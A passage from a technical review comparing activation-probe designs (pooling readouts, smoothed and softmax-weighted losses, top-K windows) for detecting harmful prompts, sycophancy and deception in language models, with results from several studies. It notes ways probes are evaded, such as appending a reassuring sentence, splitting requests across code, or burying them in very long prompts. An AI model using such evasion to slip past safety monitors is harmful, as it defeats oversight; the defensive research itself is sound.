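The heads can select tokens that are far apart, which helps when one passage names a target and a later one asks for instructions. But the probe can also combine two unrelated passages of a harmless prompt.

The differences show up in two sequences of eight token scores:

- Isolated spike: −2, −2, −2, 6, −2, −2, −2, −2
- Sustained rise: −2, −2, 2, 3, 3, 3, −2, −2

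| Readout | Isolated spike | Sustained rise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −1.00 | 0.38 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| EMA with α = 0.5, then maximum | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Maximum of rolling means, M = 4 | 0.00 | 2.75 |
| Rolling-means attention, M = 4 | −1.20 | 2.75 |
| MultiMax with two heads | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The plain maximum gives the spike a higher score than the sustained rise, so any threshold that flags the rise also flags the spike. Every other readout in the table scores the rise higher, so a threshold can flag it alone, although the EMA's two scores are close together.

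The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the probes have learned. In the attention row, the query gives the spike a third of the weight of any other token. If it gave the spike ten times the weight of any other token, the result would be 4.15, well above the score for the sustained rise. In the MultiMax row, the first head produces the scores listed above, and the second head's highest score is −4 for the spike sequence and +1 for the rise. With only the first head, MultiMax would equal the plain maximum.

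Smoothing can also hide a very short harmful request. If harmful tokens score +6 and others score −2, a 16-token window must contain at least 5 harmful tokens for its average to exceed zero. This minimum rises with the width of the window but not with the length of the prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that, on very long harmless prompts, rolling windows usually caused fewer false alarms than using the highest single-token score.

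### Harmless openings in harmful texts

Giving every token its text's label pushes up the scores of harmless openings that some harmful texts share. For a token with logit s and label y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

σ(s) − y

If a share r of the training texts with a certain opening turn harmful, the average gradient on that opening is σ(s) − r, so training pushes σ(s) towards r. The probe learns to predict how often such openings lead to harm, although it should detect whether harm has already appeared. If the alarm depends on the maximum score across tokens, a high score on the first few tokens is enough to flag a prompt that stays harmless.

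Jiao and colleagues avoid the problem by training SIREN only on averages over whole texts, at the cost of a running average's slow response.

### The loss in Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues kept whole-text labels in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but changed how much each position counts in training. Their probe works on exchanges, meaning a user's prompt together with the model's reply. The loss for one exchange takes three steps:

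1. Average the token logits z over the last 16 tokens: z̄_t = (z_(t−15) + … + z_t) / 16.
2. Give each window a weight that grows with its score: w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄_u/τ) over all windows u). They set the temperature τ to 1.
3. Add up the weighted cross-entropy losses: L = sum over t of w_t × ℓ_t, where ℓ_t is the loss of σ(z̄_t) against the label of the whole exchange.

For a text shorter than 16 tokens, they average the tokens available and make one prediction.

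The window limits the influence of single tokens. If 15 tokens each score −2, the sixteenth must score above +30 to bring the window's average above zero. The window also changes training, because the gradient on the probe's weights depends on the average of 16 hidden states. In that average, a direction present in only one token shrinks to a sixteenth of its size, so directions shared by neighbouring tokens stand out.

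With softmax weights, training barely pushes the harmless opening of a harmful text towards the label "harmful". For example, a harmful text might have two windows, an opening with a score of −4 and a later window with a score of +2. With equal weights, the gradient on the opening is −0.49, a strong push towards "harmful". With softmax weights, the opening gets only 0.25% of the weight, and the push is about 200 times weaker.

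The weights themselves also depend on the scores. If training takes this into account, the full gradient at window t is

w_t × [σ(z̄_t) − y + (ℓ_t − L)/τ]

The last term reverses the direction in which training moves the opening's score. The opening's loss is 4.02 and the weighted loss L is 0.14, so the bracket equals −0.98 + 3.88, or +2.90. Training then lowers the opening's score slightly, even though the text's label is "harmful", because it can reduce the loss by moving weight from the opening to the later window, where the prediction is already correct.

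Softmax weighting suits a detector that stops a reply after one high score, because in harmless texts it concentrates the penalty on the windows that could cause false alarms. For example, if 999 windows score −4 and one scores +2, the high-scoring window gets 29% of the total weight under softmax, compared with 0.1% under equal weighting.

This method computes a loss for every window, so each window's score is a separate prediction, whereas the softmax pooling of McKenzie and colleagues gives one prediction per text.

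### What the ablation found

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of real chatbot conversations from WildChat. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a sufficiently harmful answer and the probe never raised an alarm.

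Probes trained with neither smoothing nor softmax weights let through the most attacks. Probes with either one let through fewer, and probes with both let through the fewest. Cunningham and colleagues plot these results but don't give exact values in the text, so the size of each effect is hard to state. The probe that used both, along with all layers, had an attack success rate of about 1.4%.

Performance improved as the window grew from one token to about 16 and declined beyond that. At test time, the researchers replaced the window with an exponential moving average (EMA), which stores only one number between tokens. They did not try an EMA in training.

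They also tried training with a cumulative maximum, in which the prediction at each position is the highest score so far. This matches how the system raises alarms, but the gradient reaches only the highest-scoring window. If that is the wrong window early in training, the others get no direct correction. A second version began with ordinary predictions and gradually moved to the cumulative maximum. Both versions performed worse than the softmax-weighted loss.

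*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Sing Team, provides independent evidence by comparing several losses on the same language model, training data and probe design. The team tested how well token scores distinguished harmful passages in replies from harmless text, including the harmless openings of harmful replies. Averaged over three benchmarks, token-level AUROC was 0.923 with equal weights and 0.948 with the softmax-weighted loss from Constitutional Classifiers++. AUROC for classifying complete replies by their highest token score rose less, from 0.974 to 0.988.

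The Sing Team point out the risk that, early in training, a high score may only reflect the probe's starting weights. They therefore weight the tokens nearly equally until the probe's predictions have spread out. The token-level AUROC with this adaptive method was also 0.948, so the risk seems to have had little effect on these benchmarks.

### Labels for parts of a text

More precise labels can solve part of the problem. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each session into chunks, such as a single request, action or explanation, and label each chunk. If the labelling was inconclusive, they left the chunk unlabelled. The probe still processed its tokens as context, but the training loss had no term for that chunk. Their training set contained about a million labelled chunks.

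Iris Cyber Probe's training uses the softmax-weighted loss within each chunk but treats the weights as constants, which removes the (ℓ_t − L)/τ term from the gradient. As the temperature approaches zero, only the highest-scoring token in the chunk counts. The probe also has a small recurrent network that updates a fixed-size memory at each token, so a score can reflect earlier messages without the probe averaging over the whole session.

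Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe with labels for whole sessions and for chunks. Probes trained with chunk labels were better at locating harmful requests and actions in all three comparisons, but those trained with session labels were better at detecting whether a session contained any harm. A service that only needs to accept or reject a complete prompt may therefore gain little from costly chunk labels.

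### Requiring support from several windows

The softmax-weighted loss reduces false alarms from single tokens, but it doesn't eliminate them. Cunningham and colleagues noted that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, by Xuanli He, Bilgehan Sel and colleagues, attributes such errors to probes relying on a few technical terms. In one example, a novelist asks for fictional disease names, and the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe raises a false alarm because of terms such as "Neo-Ebola".

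The earlier probe's training data already included many harmless scientific texts. He et al. therefore argue that the training objective is also part of the problem, because with a softmax or a maximum, a few high token scores can determine the result.

They keep the 16-token windows but replace the softmax-weighted loss. For each text, they average the K highest window scores, with K = 8, and compute one cross-entropy loss on that average. Training therefore pushes all eight scores up for harmful texts and down for harmless ones.

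Under this rule, a single token can still decide the result, because the windows overlap. A new window ends at every token, so each token can appear in 16 consecutive windows. If one token scores +46 and its neighbours all score −2, all 16 windows that contain it average +1, and so do the top eight.

The top-K rule may also help because it puts all the weight on the eight highest-scoring windows. In a long harmful text with 16 windows scoring +2 and 2,984 scoring −4, softmax weighting would leave 32% of the weight on the low-scoring windows. He and colleagues found that a K of 8 worked better than 4 or 16.

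Their second change is a penalty on uneven scores. Each window gets a weight p_t = σ(z̄_t/2), so high-scoring windows count more. The penalty is the weighted variance of the window scores:

μ = (sum of p_t × z̄_t) / (sum of p_t)

V = (sum of p_t × (z̄_t − μ)²) / (sum of p_t)

Suppose nine windows score −2 and one scores +4. Then μ is −0.40 and V is 7.0. If all ten windows scored −1.4, the plain average would be the same, but V would be zero. He et al. describe the penalty as favouring coherent stretches of evidence, but the formula doesn't use the windows' positions, so shuffling the windows would leave V unchanged.

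They multiply V by 0.01 and add it to the loss for harmless texts only. Evidence in a harmful conversation can appear in separate places, such as an initial request and a later follow-up, so penalising its high scores could suppress valid signals. The ablation supports this choice, since applying the penalty to all texts gave lower results with the top-K rule on chemical weapons data in all three models.

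### How much the change helped

The main gains came on biology data. The table gives log-space AUROC as a percentage, averaged over two test sets:

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ loss | 65.4% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Same loss with variance penalty | 69.0% | 63.2% | 72.8% |
| Top-K windows | 78.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Top-K windows with variance penalty | 82.2% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

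The top-K rule accounts for most of the improvement. He and colleagues also report that recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by "35.55%" over strong streaming baselines. This is probably a gain in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report alongside it in log-space AUROC is the difference between 82.15% and 65.35% for Llama (the relative increase would be 25.7%). If so, the baseline's recall was at most 64.45%.

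Much of the gain comes from one of the two test sets, an in-house collection of harmful and harmless conversations about biology. The reported averages imply that log-space AUROC on Qwen rose by about 32 points on this set. It rose by only 7 points on the other set, which contrasts weapons-related attacks with ordinary WildChat conversations. The method therefore seems most useful when harmless and harmful texts share vocabulary. On chemical weapons data, the full method gained only 2 to 3 points over the Constitutional Classifiers++ loss, and results on Llama varied by a similar amount between training runs.

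Technical terms still caused errors. He et al. wrote 448 clearly harmless prompts that contained biological keywords, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a spelling mistake. AUROC fell for every probe on this set. The new probe beat the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, but ranked second overall. Most probes also flagged questions about a computer game in which players spread a virus.

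The advantage largely disappeared on shorter, more general texts. The biology and chemistry exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, while the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues averaged about 300. These are the log-space AUROCs averaged over the six general test sets:

| Probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 69.7% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
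| Mean pooling | 67.1% | 68.3% | 70.8% |
| Top-K windows with variance penalty | 66.5% | 67.2% | 67.9% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ loss | 65.9% | 65.7% | 68.2% |

Both probes designed for streaming did worse than a plain mean. He et al. say their method trails the best alternative by at most 1.4 points, but the gaps in these averages are 2.4 to 4.4 points. But on ordinary AUROC, their method came first on all three models by 0.2 to 0.3 points, so it is weaker only at low false positive rates.

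He and colleagues suggest that the short texts give a streaming probe less sustained evidence, and that the labels for "high stakes" follow looser criteria. Dilution is also a smaller problem in 300 tokens than in 3,000, so taking the maximum score has less to correct. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two kinds of text differ in subject, labels and length.

### Scoring prompts without replies

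*Constitutional Classifiers++* and the work of He and colleagues both score prompts together with replies, so their recall figures don't apply directly to a check on the prompt alone. Some attacks scatter a harmful request across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often became detectable only once the model had started to answer, so a probe that reads only the prompt would often miss them.

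The false-alarm arithmetic and the smoothing formulas apply unchanged to prompts because neither depends on who wrote the tokens. The argument for the softmax-weighted loss also applies whenever a system takes the maximum score over a prompt, because a high score on a harmless opening would still flag the whole prompt. But a system that waits for the end of prefill doesn't need to classify every prefix, so it can score the prompt by the average of its top K windows or use attention pooling.

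Window sizes and thresholds need retuning. "How do I pick a lock" is much shorter than a 16-token window, so if it appears inside a longer prompt, the surrounding text will lower the window's average score. Alfano and colleagues set separate thresholds for requests and for the model's actions because harmless examples of the two had different score distributions.

The representation re-use study by Cunningham and colleagues provides the clearest test of smoothing on prompts alone. They trained mean and EMA probes in the same way on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The EMA probe's log-space AUROC fell between those of two separate classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. The mean probe scored below the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. Switching from a mean to a smoothed maximum therefore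 improved detection considerably on these prompts.

Alfano and colleagues also tested their probe on single requests, using 1,000 harmful questions about hacking techniques and 750 harmless ones about cybersecurity. At the stricter of their two thresholds, the recurrent probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. The recurrent network's memory had helped to locate harm in long sessions, but on these single requests a probe without the network performed almost the same, catching 66.7% and flagging 2.1%.

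## Direct comparisons of the readouts on the same data

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 isolate the effect of the readout by changing it while keeping the language model, layer and training data the same. They disagree about which readout is best. The last token does consistently poorly in one study and beats every alternative in another. Only one study tests probes purely on unsafe and harmless prompts. The others include model replies, medical reports, emails or descriptions of how companies handled personal data, so their rankings may not apply to detecting unsafe prompts.

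### Results that favour pooling

McKenzie and colleagues compared six readouts on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. They trained every probe on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o, which pair high-stakes situations with similar low-stakes ones. The six test sets came from other sources: conversations with a chatbot (Anthropic's HH-RLHF), conversations involving software tools, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and short prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Some of these texts are prompts alone and others include replies. GPT-4o also labelled the test texts, and its labels matched those of human annotators on about 87% of the examples the annotators checked.

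In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, with similar scores. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, but softmax was slightly ahead on the test data, where attention averaged 0.916 across six datasets. They plot the other readouts' scores without giving the values, but describe the last token as consistently poor. The maximum and the maximum of 40-token rolling means also did worse than the top three, except on the doctor-patient dialogues, where they nearly matched them. That test set has only 86 dialogues, so the exception may be due to chance. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe had a recall of 43%, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested as a monitor.

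McKenzie and colleagues explain this ranking by saying that the label often depends on the whole conversation. That explanation is incomplete, because the language model's attention lets the last token's state depend on every earlier token as well. It works only if that state has lost some of the context or holds it in a form the probe can't use.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* repeats part of this comparison on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The probes used activations from layer 20 of 32. They were trained on a sample of the same synthetic texts and tested on the 2,984 HH-RLHF conversations. With logistic regression, AUROC was 0.774 for the mean, 0.755 for attention and 0.686 for the last token. The confidence intervals for the mean and attention probes overlap, but both lie well above the interval for the last-token probe. All three scores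 are far below the 0.95 that McKenzie and colleagues report for their probes on the same conversations, possibly because the model is smaller.

Guan and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for the mean. They trained probes on layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B, using prompts with safe and unsafe replies from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and tested them on replies generated by Qwen. AUROC was 0.982 for the mean, 0.972 for the last token, 0.971 for a rolling window and 0.965 for attention. These probes detect unsafe replies, so the last token here is the last token of the reply.

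### Results that count against the mean

Cunningham and colleagues' study of representation re-use is the only one of the six restricted to prompts. They probed a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family using two sets of harmful test prompts. The first was about 4,000 variations on a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, some of them disguised in ways absent from the training data. The second was 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful replies from a model when people tried to break an earlier safety system. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, which has many borderline cases.

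The suffix probe, which reads the last token of an added question about biological harm, scored about the same as the moving-average probe on log-space AUROC. Both scored well above the mean probe, which did worse than even the smallest dedicated classifier.

The mean and moving-average probes differ only in how they combine token scores at test time, so a better-trained direction can't explain the gap between them. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the gap to long prompts in which only a small fraction of the text is dangerous. But the overall score mixes long and short prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from length.

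The experiment provides less evidence about the final token because it has no probe that reads the prompt's own last token. The suffix probe's success could come from its position, the added question, or the extra tokens the model had for processing the prompt.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026), an audit of systems that check texts against written rules, provides the clearest result in favour of the last token. Its main dataset, OmniCompliance, covers 20 domains, including data protection, health privacy and financial regulation, and pairs each rule with a description of a case. For example, a rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the case might describe a company that kept it for 400. Sadhu and colleagues deleted the field that stated the outcome, then ran each text through Llama-3.2-1B.

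Their probe's direction for each domain is the difference between the average last-token hidden states of the compliant and violating cases, computed without gradient descent. They choose the layer on validation data. AUROC averaged 0.952 over the 20 domains for the last token, 0.885 for max pooling (probably taken coordinate by coordinate), and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens, which was significantly worse than the last token in 15 domains.

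Sadhu and colleagues also tested a fourth readout, which averaged over only the response tokens and reached an AUROC of 0.932. This closed about four fifths of the gap between the mean over all tokens and the last token. Most of that gap therefore came from including tokens outside the response, not from averaging.

Choosing the best of 17 layers on validation data raises the score of any direction, even a random one. Random directions selected this way averaged an AUROC of 0.714, and in nine domains the mean over all tokens did no better. The last-token probe still reached 0.955 with the rule deleted, and a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews reached 0.914. The last token may therefore be the best place to read a general tone of wrongdoing, which is an easier task than deciding whether a case breaks a particular rule.

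*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for sycophancy. In each example, a user who claims to be a professor states a belief, and a one-line reply either states the truth or goes along with a false claim. The probes read only the reply, at layer 19. They were trained on subjects such as cities and translations and tested on 1,000 arithmetic examples. Last-token probes scored higher than mean-pooled probes, by 0.847 to 0.825 with logistic regression and by 0.879 to 0.802 with a difference of class means.

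For a third behaviour, deception, the ranking of the readouts depended on the fitting method. The probes, which read replies at layer 12, were trained on statements of fact that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They were tested on 796 examples in which the assistant, or a character it plays, may have a reason to lie.

### The scores side by side

The table gives AUROC, except where it describes a result in words. Each row covers a different task, so scores are comparable only within a row.

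| Study and task | How the direction was fitted | Last token | Mean | Attention | Maximum or smoothed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues: high-stakes texts | Trained | Consistently poor | Close to attention | 0.916 | Below the mean overall |
| Cunningham and colleagues: bioweapon prompts | Trained | Suffix version only, level with the moving average | Lowest | Not tested | Moving average, well above the mean |
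| Sadhu and colleagues: rule violations | Difference of means | 0.952 | 0.853 | Not tested | 0.885 |
| Guan and colleagues: unsafe replies | Trained | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.965 | 0.971 |
| *Probing and Steering*: high-stakes conversations | Trained | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 | Not tested |
| The same conversations | Difference of means | 0.687 | 0.737 | Not applicable | Not tested |
| *Probing and Steering*: sycophantic replies | Trained | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 | Not tested |
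| The same replies | Difference of means | 0.879 | 0.802 | Not applicable | Not tested |
| *Probing and Steering*: deceptive replies | Trained | 0.571 | 0.722 | 0.685 | Not tested |
| The same replies | Difference of means | 0.696 | 0.679 | Not applicable | Not tested |

None of the table's rows with numbers compares a plain final-token probe with a mean probe on unsafe prompts alone. Attention pooling comes first in only one of the four rows that report scores for it and the other readouts. But it never comes last on the three behaviours in *Probing and Steering*, while the last token and the mean each come last at least once. This fits EleutherAI's finding that attention probes mostly match the better of the two simpler readouts.

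### Where the evidence lies in the text

The most natural explanation for the disagreement is that the readouts suit different labels. A mean works better when the evidence is spread through the text, and a last-token readout works better when it is near the end. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* explains its results this way. The sycophancy replies share their opening words and differ mainly in the final answer, which either repeats the user's claim or contradicts it. In one example, the attention probe gave the answer token 38% of its weight. Equal weighting would have given it about 8%, since the replies are about a dozen tokens long.

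With both fitting methods, the mean performs better on high-stakes conversations and the last token performs better on sycophancy. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between separate papers, because the model and most of the procedure are the same. It still isn't a controlled test, because the two tasks also differ in training data, the layer used, text length and whether the probe reads the user's words.

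Sadhu and colleagues ran a controlled test of position for the last token by reordering each text so that it ended with the rule instead of the case. The last token's AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.668, below the average for random directions, so its lead had depended on the case coming last. They don't report the mean readout's AUROC on the reordered texts. If it stayed near 0.853, the mean would outperform the last token, but it might also fall, since the case tokens could no longer draw on the rule, which now comes after them.

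Unsafe prompts can have either structure. A long role play with "How do I pick a lock" in its last line resembles the compliance texts, and one with the same question in its first line resembles the reordered texts. A developer can't rely on the question's position, because the user chooses it.

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes missed high-stakes cases in the tool-use conversations because the stakes depended on how a company was using the model. For example, a routine request for a share price matters more when the answer feeds into real trades. That information isn't in the conversation's text, so no readout can recover it.

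### How the text ends

A fixed ending should help the last-token readout because it makes hidden states from different prompts easier to compare. The compliance texts all follow one format, and so do the sycophancy replies, while the HH-RLHF conversations can stop after almost any word. The last-token readout did better on the two uniform datasets and worse on HH-RLHF, which fits this explanation. But the uniform datasets also have the evidence near the end, so these results can't separate the effect of a fixed ending from the effect of where the evidence appears.

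Sadhu and colleagues tested different wordings of the format. The last token's AUROC stayed within 0.008 of 0.947 with a paraphrased instruction, a one-line version or the model's own chat template. But AUROC may be the wrong measure of how much templates matter. In Llorente-Saguer's experiment, a chat template raised the last token's recall at a strict threshold far more than its AUROC.

Template tokens can also distort a mean. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* excludes them from the high-stakes texts, where they had made up 53% of the tokens in the training examples. If they took the same share of every text and always had the same score, they would shift every mean in the same way and leave the ranking unchanged. But a template has a fixed length, so it takes up more of a short prompt than of a long one. Suppose a template has 30 tokens that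 score 0. A harmful 30-token prompt whose own tokens average +2 gets a mean of

(30 × 2 + 30 × 0) / 60 = 1.0

and a harmless 270-token prompt whose tokens average +1.5 gets

(270 × 1.5 + 30 × 0) / 300 = 1.35

The harmless prompt ranks higher even though its own tokens score lower. Excluding the template corrects the order. It also means the last-token probe in this experiment reads the conversation's final word or punctuation mark instead of the closing marker, which is the same in every conversation. Excluding the template may have helped the mean probe and hurt the last-token probe, but the study doesn't report results with the template included.

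The last token's sensitivity to endings is a weakness if users can exploit it. Sadhu and colleagues appended one sentence in a law-abiding tone to cases that their probe had correctly flagged. The probe then accepted 72.4% of them, whereas the same change affected only 3.4% of the violations that a word-count classifier had caught. A sentence with the opposite verdict at the start of the text had almost no effect. A 13-token sentence after a 300-token case has about 4% of the weight in a mean, so a mean-pooled probe should be harder to mislead, but Sadhu and colleagues didn't run the attack on one. In a chat service, the closing template tokens would also come between the user's last sentence and the position that a final-token probe reads.

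Guan and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that the last token needs a consistent position. Their last-token and rolling probes had almost the same AUROC on finished replies. They also ran the probes throughout each reply and raised an alarm at the first score above a threshold. The last-token probe, which used the most recent token, caught 61.8% of the unsafe replies and raised false alarms on 14.5% of the safe ones. The rolling probe caught 91.3% and raised false alarms on 1.7%. The last-token probe may have done worse because most tokens in an unfinished reply don't resemble the end of a finished one. But scores from single tokens are also noisier than rolling averages, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

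### The length of the text

Dilution is a reason to expect the mean to do worse on longer texts, and Cunningham and colleagues use it to explain their result. Length can't explain the whole disagreement, though. The test sets of McKenzie and colleagues have average lengths between 23 and 804 tokens, and the last token did poorly across them. The HH-RLHF conversations average 276 tokens, and the mean does better than the last token on them. The compliance texts are at most 512 tokens long, and the mean scores 0.099 lower than the last token on them. These ranges overlap, so the better readout can differ between two texts of the same length.

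Dilution depends on the share of the text that contains the evidence, and length is only a rough guide to that share. For example, most sentences in a 700-token medical report about a dying patient may contain evidence of high stakes, while the only evidence of harm in a 100-token prompt may be six words long.

An appended sentence can also affect a last-token probe less when the text is long. Sadhu and colleagues added their reassuring sentence to replies of about 1,000 tokens and found that it moved the probe's score about 22 times less than it had on the shorter case texts. They suggest that a short ending has less influence after a long and varied text. Part of the difference arose because their system cut off the end of the longest replies, which removed the sentence from 19% of them.

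Truncation also undermines their only result that seems to bear directly on long texts. Their last-token probe did no better than chance (AUROC 0.46) on a separate benchmark of long cases, but typical cases were longer than the text their system could read, so the probe never reached the end of them. None of the six studies lengthens the same prompts step by step and compares the readouts at each length.

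### Trained weights and differences of class means

Sadhu and colleagues fitted their direction as a difference of class means, while most of the studies that favour pooling trained their weights. A difference of means ignores how much each coordinate varies within a class. Suppose the two classes differ by 1 on average in each of two independent coordinates, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.5 for the first coordinate and 5 for the second. The difference of means gives both coordinates the same weight, so noise in the second obscures the signal in the first. If the values follow normal distributions, the AUROC is 0.61. A trained probe can learn to give the first coordinate 100 times as much weight as the second, which raises the AUROC to 0.92.

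A mean over a whole text includes variation in subject matter, such as differences between regulations. A difference of means can't learn to ignore that variation, so this method may have lowered the mean-pooled probe's performance in the compliance study. The word-count classifier's higher AUROC, 0.896 against the mean-pooled probe's 0.853, supports this explanation. That classifier also uses the whole text, but it learns a weight for every word. The whole text therefore contained useful evidence that the mean-pooled direction did not capture.

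*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares difference of means and logistic regression on both the mean-pooled and last-token readouts. On unfamiliar data, switching from difference of means to logistic regression raised the mean-pooled probe's AUROC by 0.037 for high-stakes conversations, 0.023 for sycophancy and 0.043 for deception, but lowered the last-token probe's AUROC by 0.001, 0.032 and 0.125, respectively.

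For deception, the better readout depended on how the probe was trained. The last token had a small lead under a difference of means, with overlapping confidence intervals, but the mean-pooled readout had a large lead under logistic regression. One possible cause is overfitting. The deception probes were trained on pairs built from only 306 facts, while each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, and the logistic probe on the last token scored 0.996 on familiar data but only 0.571 on the test sets.

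It is unclear whether training the weights would also close the gap in the compliance study by Sadhu and colleagues. They tested their probes on cases from the same domains that supplied the training examples, and the pattern is less consistent on familiar data. For high-stakes texts like those used in training, logistic regression raised the last token's AUROC by 0.083 and the mean's by only 0.031. In the compliance study, a logistic probe trained on the last token with ten pairs of examples beat the difference of means by just 0.003 on average. Sadhu and colleagues don't report a logistic probe on the mean, which is needed to settle the question.

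### Training data and the choice of layer

The ranking among pooled readouts depends on the amount of training data. McKenzie and colleagues found that their mean probe did best only on the smaller training sets. This doesn't explain why the last-token readout does well in one study and badly in another.

The balance of harmful and harmless examples may also matter. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 150 positive examples and compared last-token, mean, softmax, attention and coordinate-wise maximum readouts. The tasks were detecting spam emails from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and dishonest replies from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B. They ran each experiment once with equal numbers of positive and negative examples and once with many more negatives, up to 1,750 for spam.

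With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was 0.007 or less. Tyagi and Heimersheim plot the results for each readout instead of tabulating them, but they note that on spam, attention probes had a lower AUROC when negatives far outnumbered positives, yet often had high recall at a 1% false positive rate when the classes were balanced.

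This may reflect the training procedure more than attention pooling. Tyagi and Heimersheim describe training their linear and sparse autoencoder probes with a loss that gives both classes equal total weight, but mention no such correction for attention probes. Without it, 10 spam emails among 1,750 others would make up less than 0.6% of the examples in the loss. The tasks are also quite different from detecting unsafe prompts, and spam is a fairly easy concept for a modern model.

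Training on examples from the target data can matter more than which of the leading readouts is used. In an online summary of their study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. The differences between their attention, softmax and mean probes were small by comparison.

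The choice of layer may also explain some of the differences between readouts, but none of the six studies isolates its effect. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 using an early probe design, and their published layer comparison uses the mean probe. *Probing and Steering* also chose its layers using mean-pooled states. If evidence of harm builds up gradually across layers at the last position, as Mohammad's measurements suggest, a layer that works well for the mean may be too early for the last token. Two results limit how much layer choice can explain. The last token did better on sycophancy at a layer chosen for the mean, and it did worse on high-stakes conversations at layer 20 of 32, well past the middle. A fair comparison would choose the best layer for each readout separately.

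### The choice of metric

Which readout does better can depend on the metric, even when the metrics are calculated from the same scores. On the HH-RLHF conversations, the logistic probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* had AUROCs of 0.774 with the mean and 0.686 with the last token. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected 5.1% of the high-stakes conversations with the mean and 5.5% with the last token, or about 76 and 82 of 1,492. The mean did better only at false positive rates too high for a service that blocks prompts automatically.

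On familiar data, the same two probes show the opposite effect. Their AUROCs are close, at 0.993 and 0.968, but at a 1% false positive rate the mean probe detects 86.2% of unsafe prompts and the last-token probe detects 68.4%.

The studies are harder to reconcile because they use different metrics. Cunningham and colleagues rank readouts by log-space AUROC, which covers only low false positive rates, while Sadhu and colleagues compare pooling methods by ordinary AUROC. Mean pooling might have looked better in the first study, or worse in the second, if both had used the same metric.

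Recall can also be misleading when thresholds don't transfer to the test data. Guan and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on calibration data. On the test data, the mean had 98.6% recall with a 19.0% false positive rate, attention 96.8% with 14.5%, the rolling window 96.2% with 12.2%, and the last token 95.4% with 10.4%. Recall and false positive rate rank the methods in the same order, so the differences in recall may only reflect how low each threshold ended up. The fairest comparison of recall in their results is at the stricter setting, where the mean and attention probes had the same false positive rate of 3.9%. There the mean caught 89.6% of unsafe replies and attention caught 85.5%.

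## Long prompts and conversations

Most texts in these comparisons have fewer than 1,000 tokens. But users can paste whole code repositories into a prompt, or work towards a harmful request over several messages. Kramár and colleagues tested both cases, with prompts of up to about a million tokens.

### Cyber-attack requests placed in code

Their probes detect requests for help with cyber-attacks from the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. The training set they list has 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 conversations that turn harmful. They trained each probe design 100 times, then used validation data containing only short prompts to choose the best run and its threshold. Long prompts therefore played no part in training the probes or in choosing the runs and thresholds.

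The researchers made long harmless prompts by adding code from related open-source repositories before or after real coding requests. These prompts average over 900,000 tokens. They made the attacks by placing a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository, and removed attacks whose requests also appeared in the training data. The published percentages are consistent with 231 long attacks and 812 long harmless prompts.

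| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Rolling-means attention (the "selected" probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-means attention, read with MultiMax | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Attention, read with MultiMax | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |

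"Read with MultiMax" means that the probe used its own readout in training and the highest value from each head at test time.

### Why the readouts fail differently

The mean fails because it dilutes short requests. A 100-token request gets only about 0.01% of the weight in a 900,000-token prompt. The probe caught 2 of the 231 attacks (0.9%), hardly more than the share of harmless prompts it flagged.

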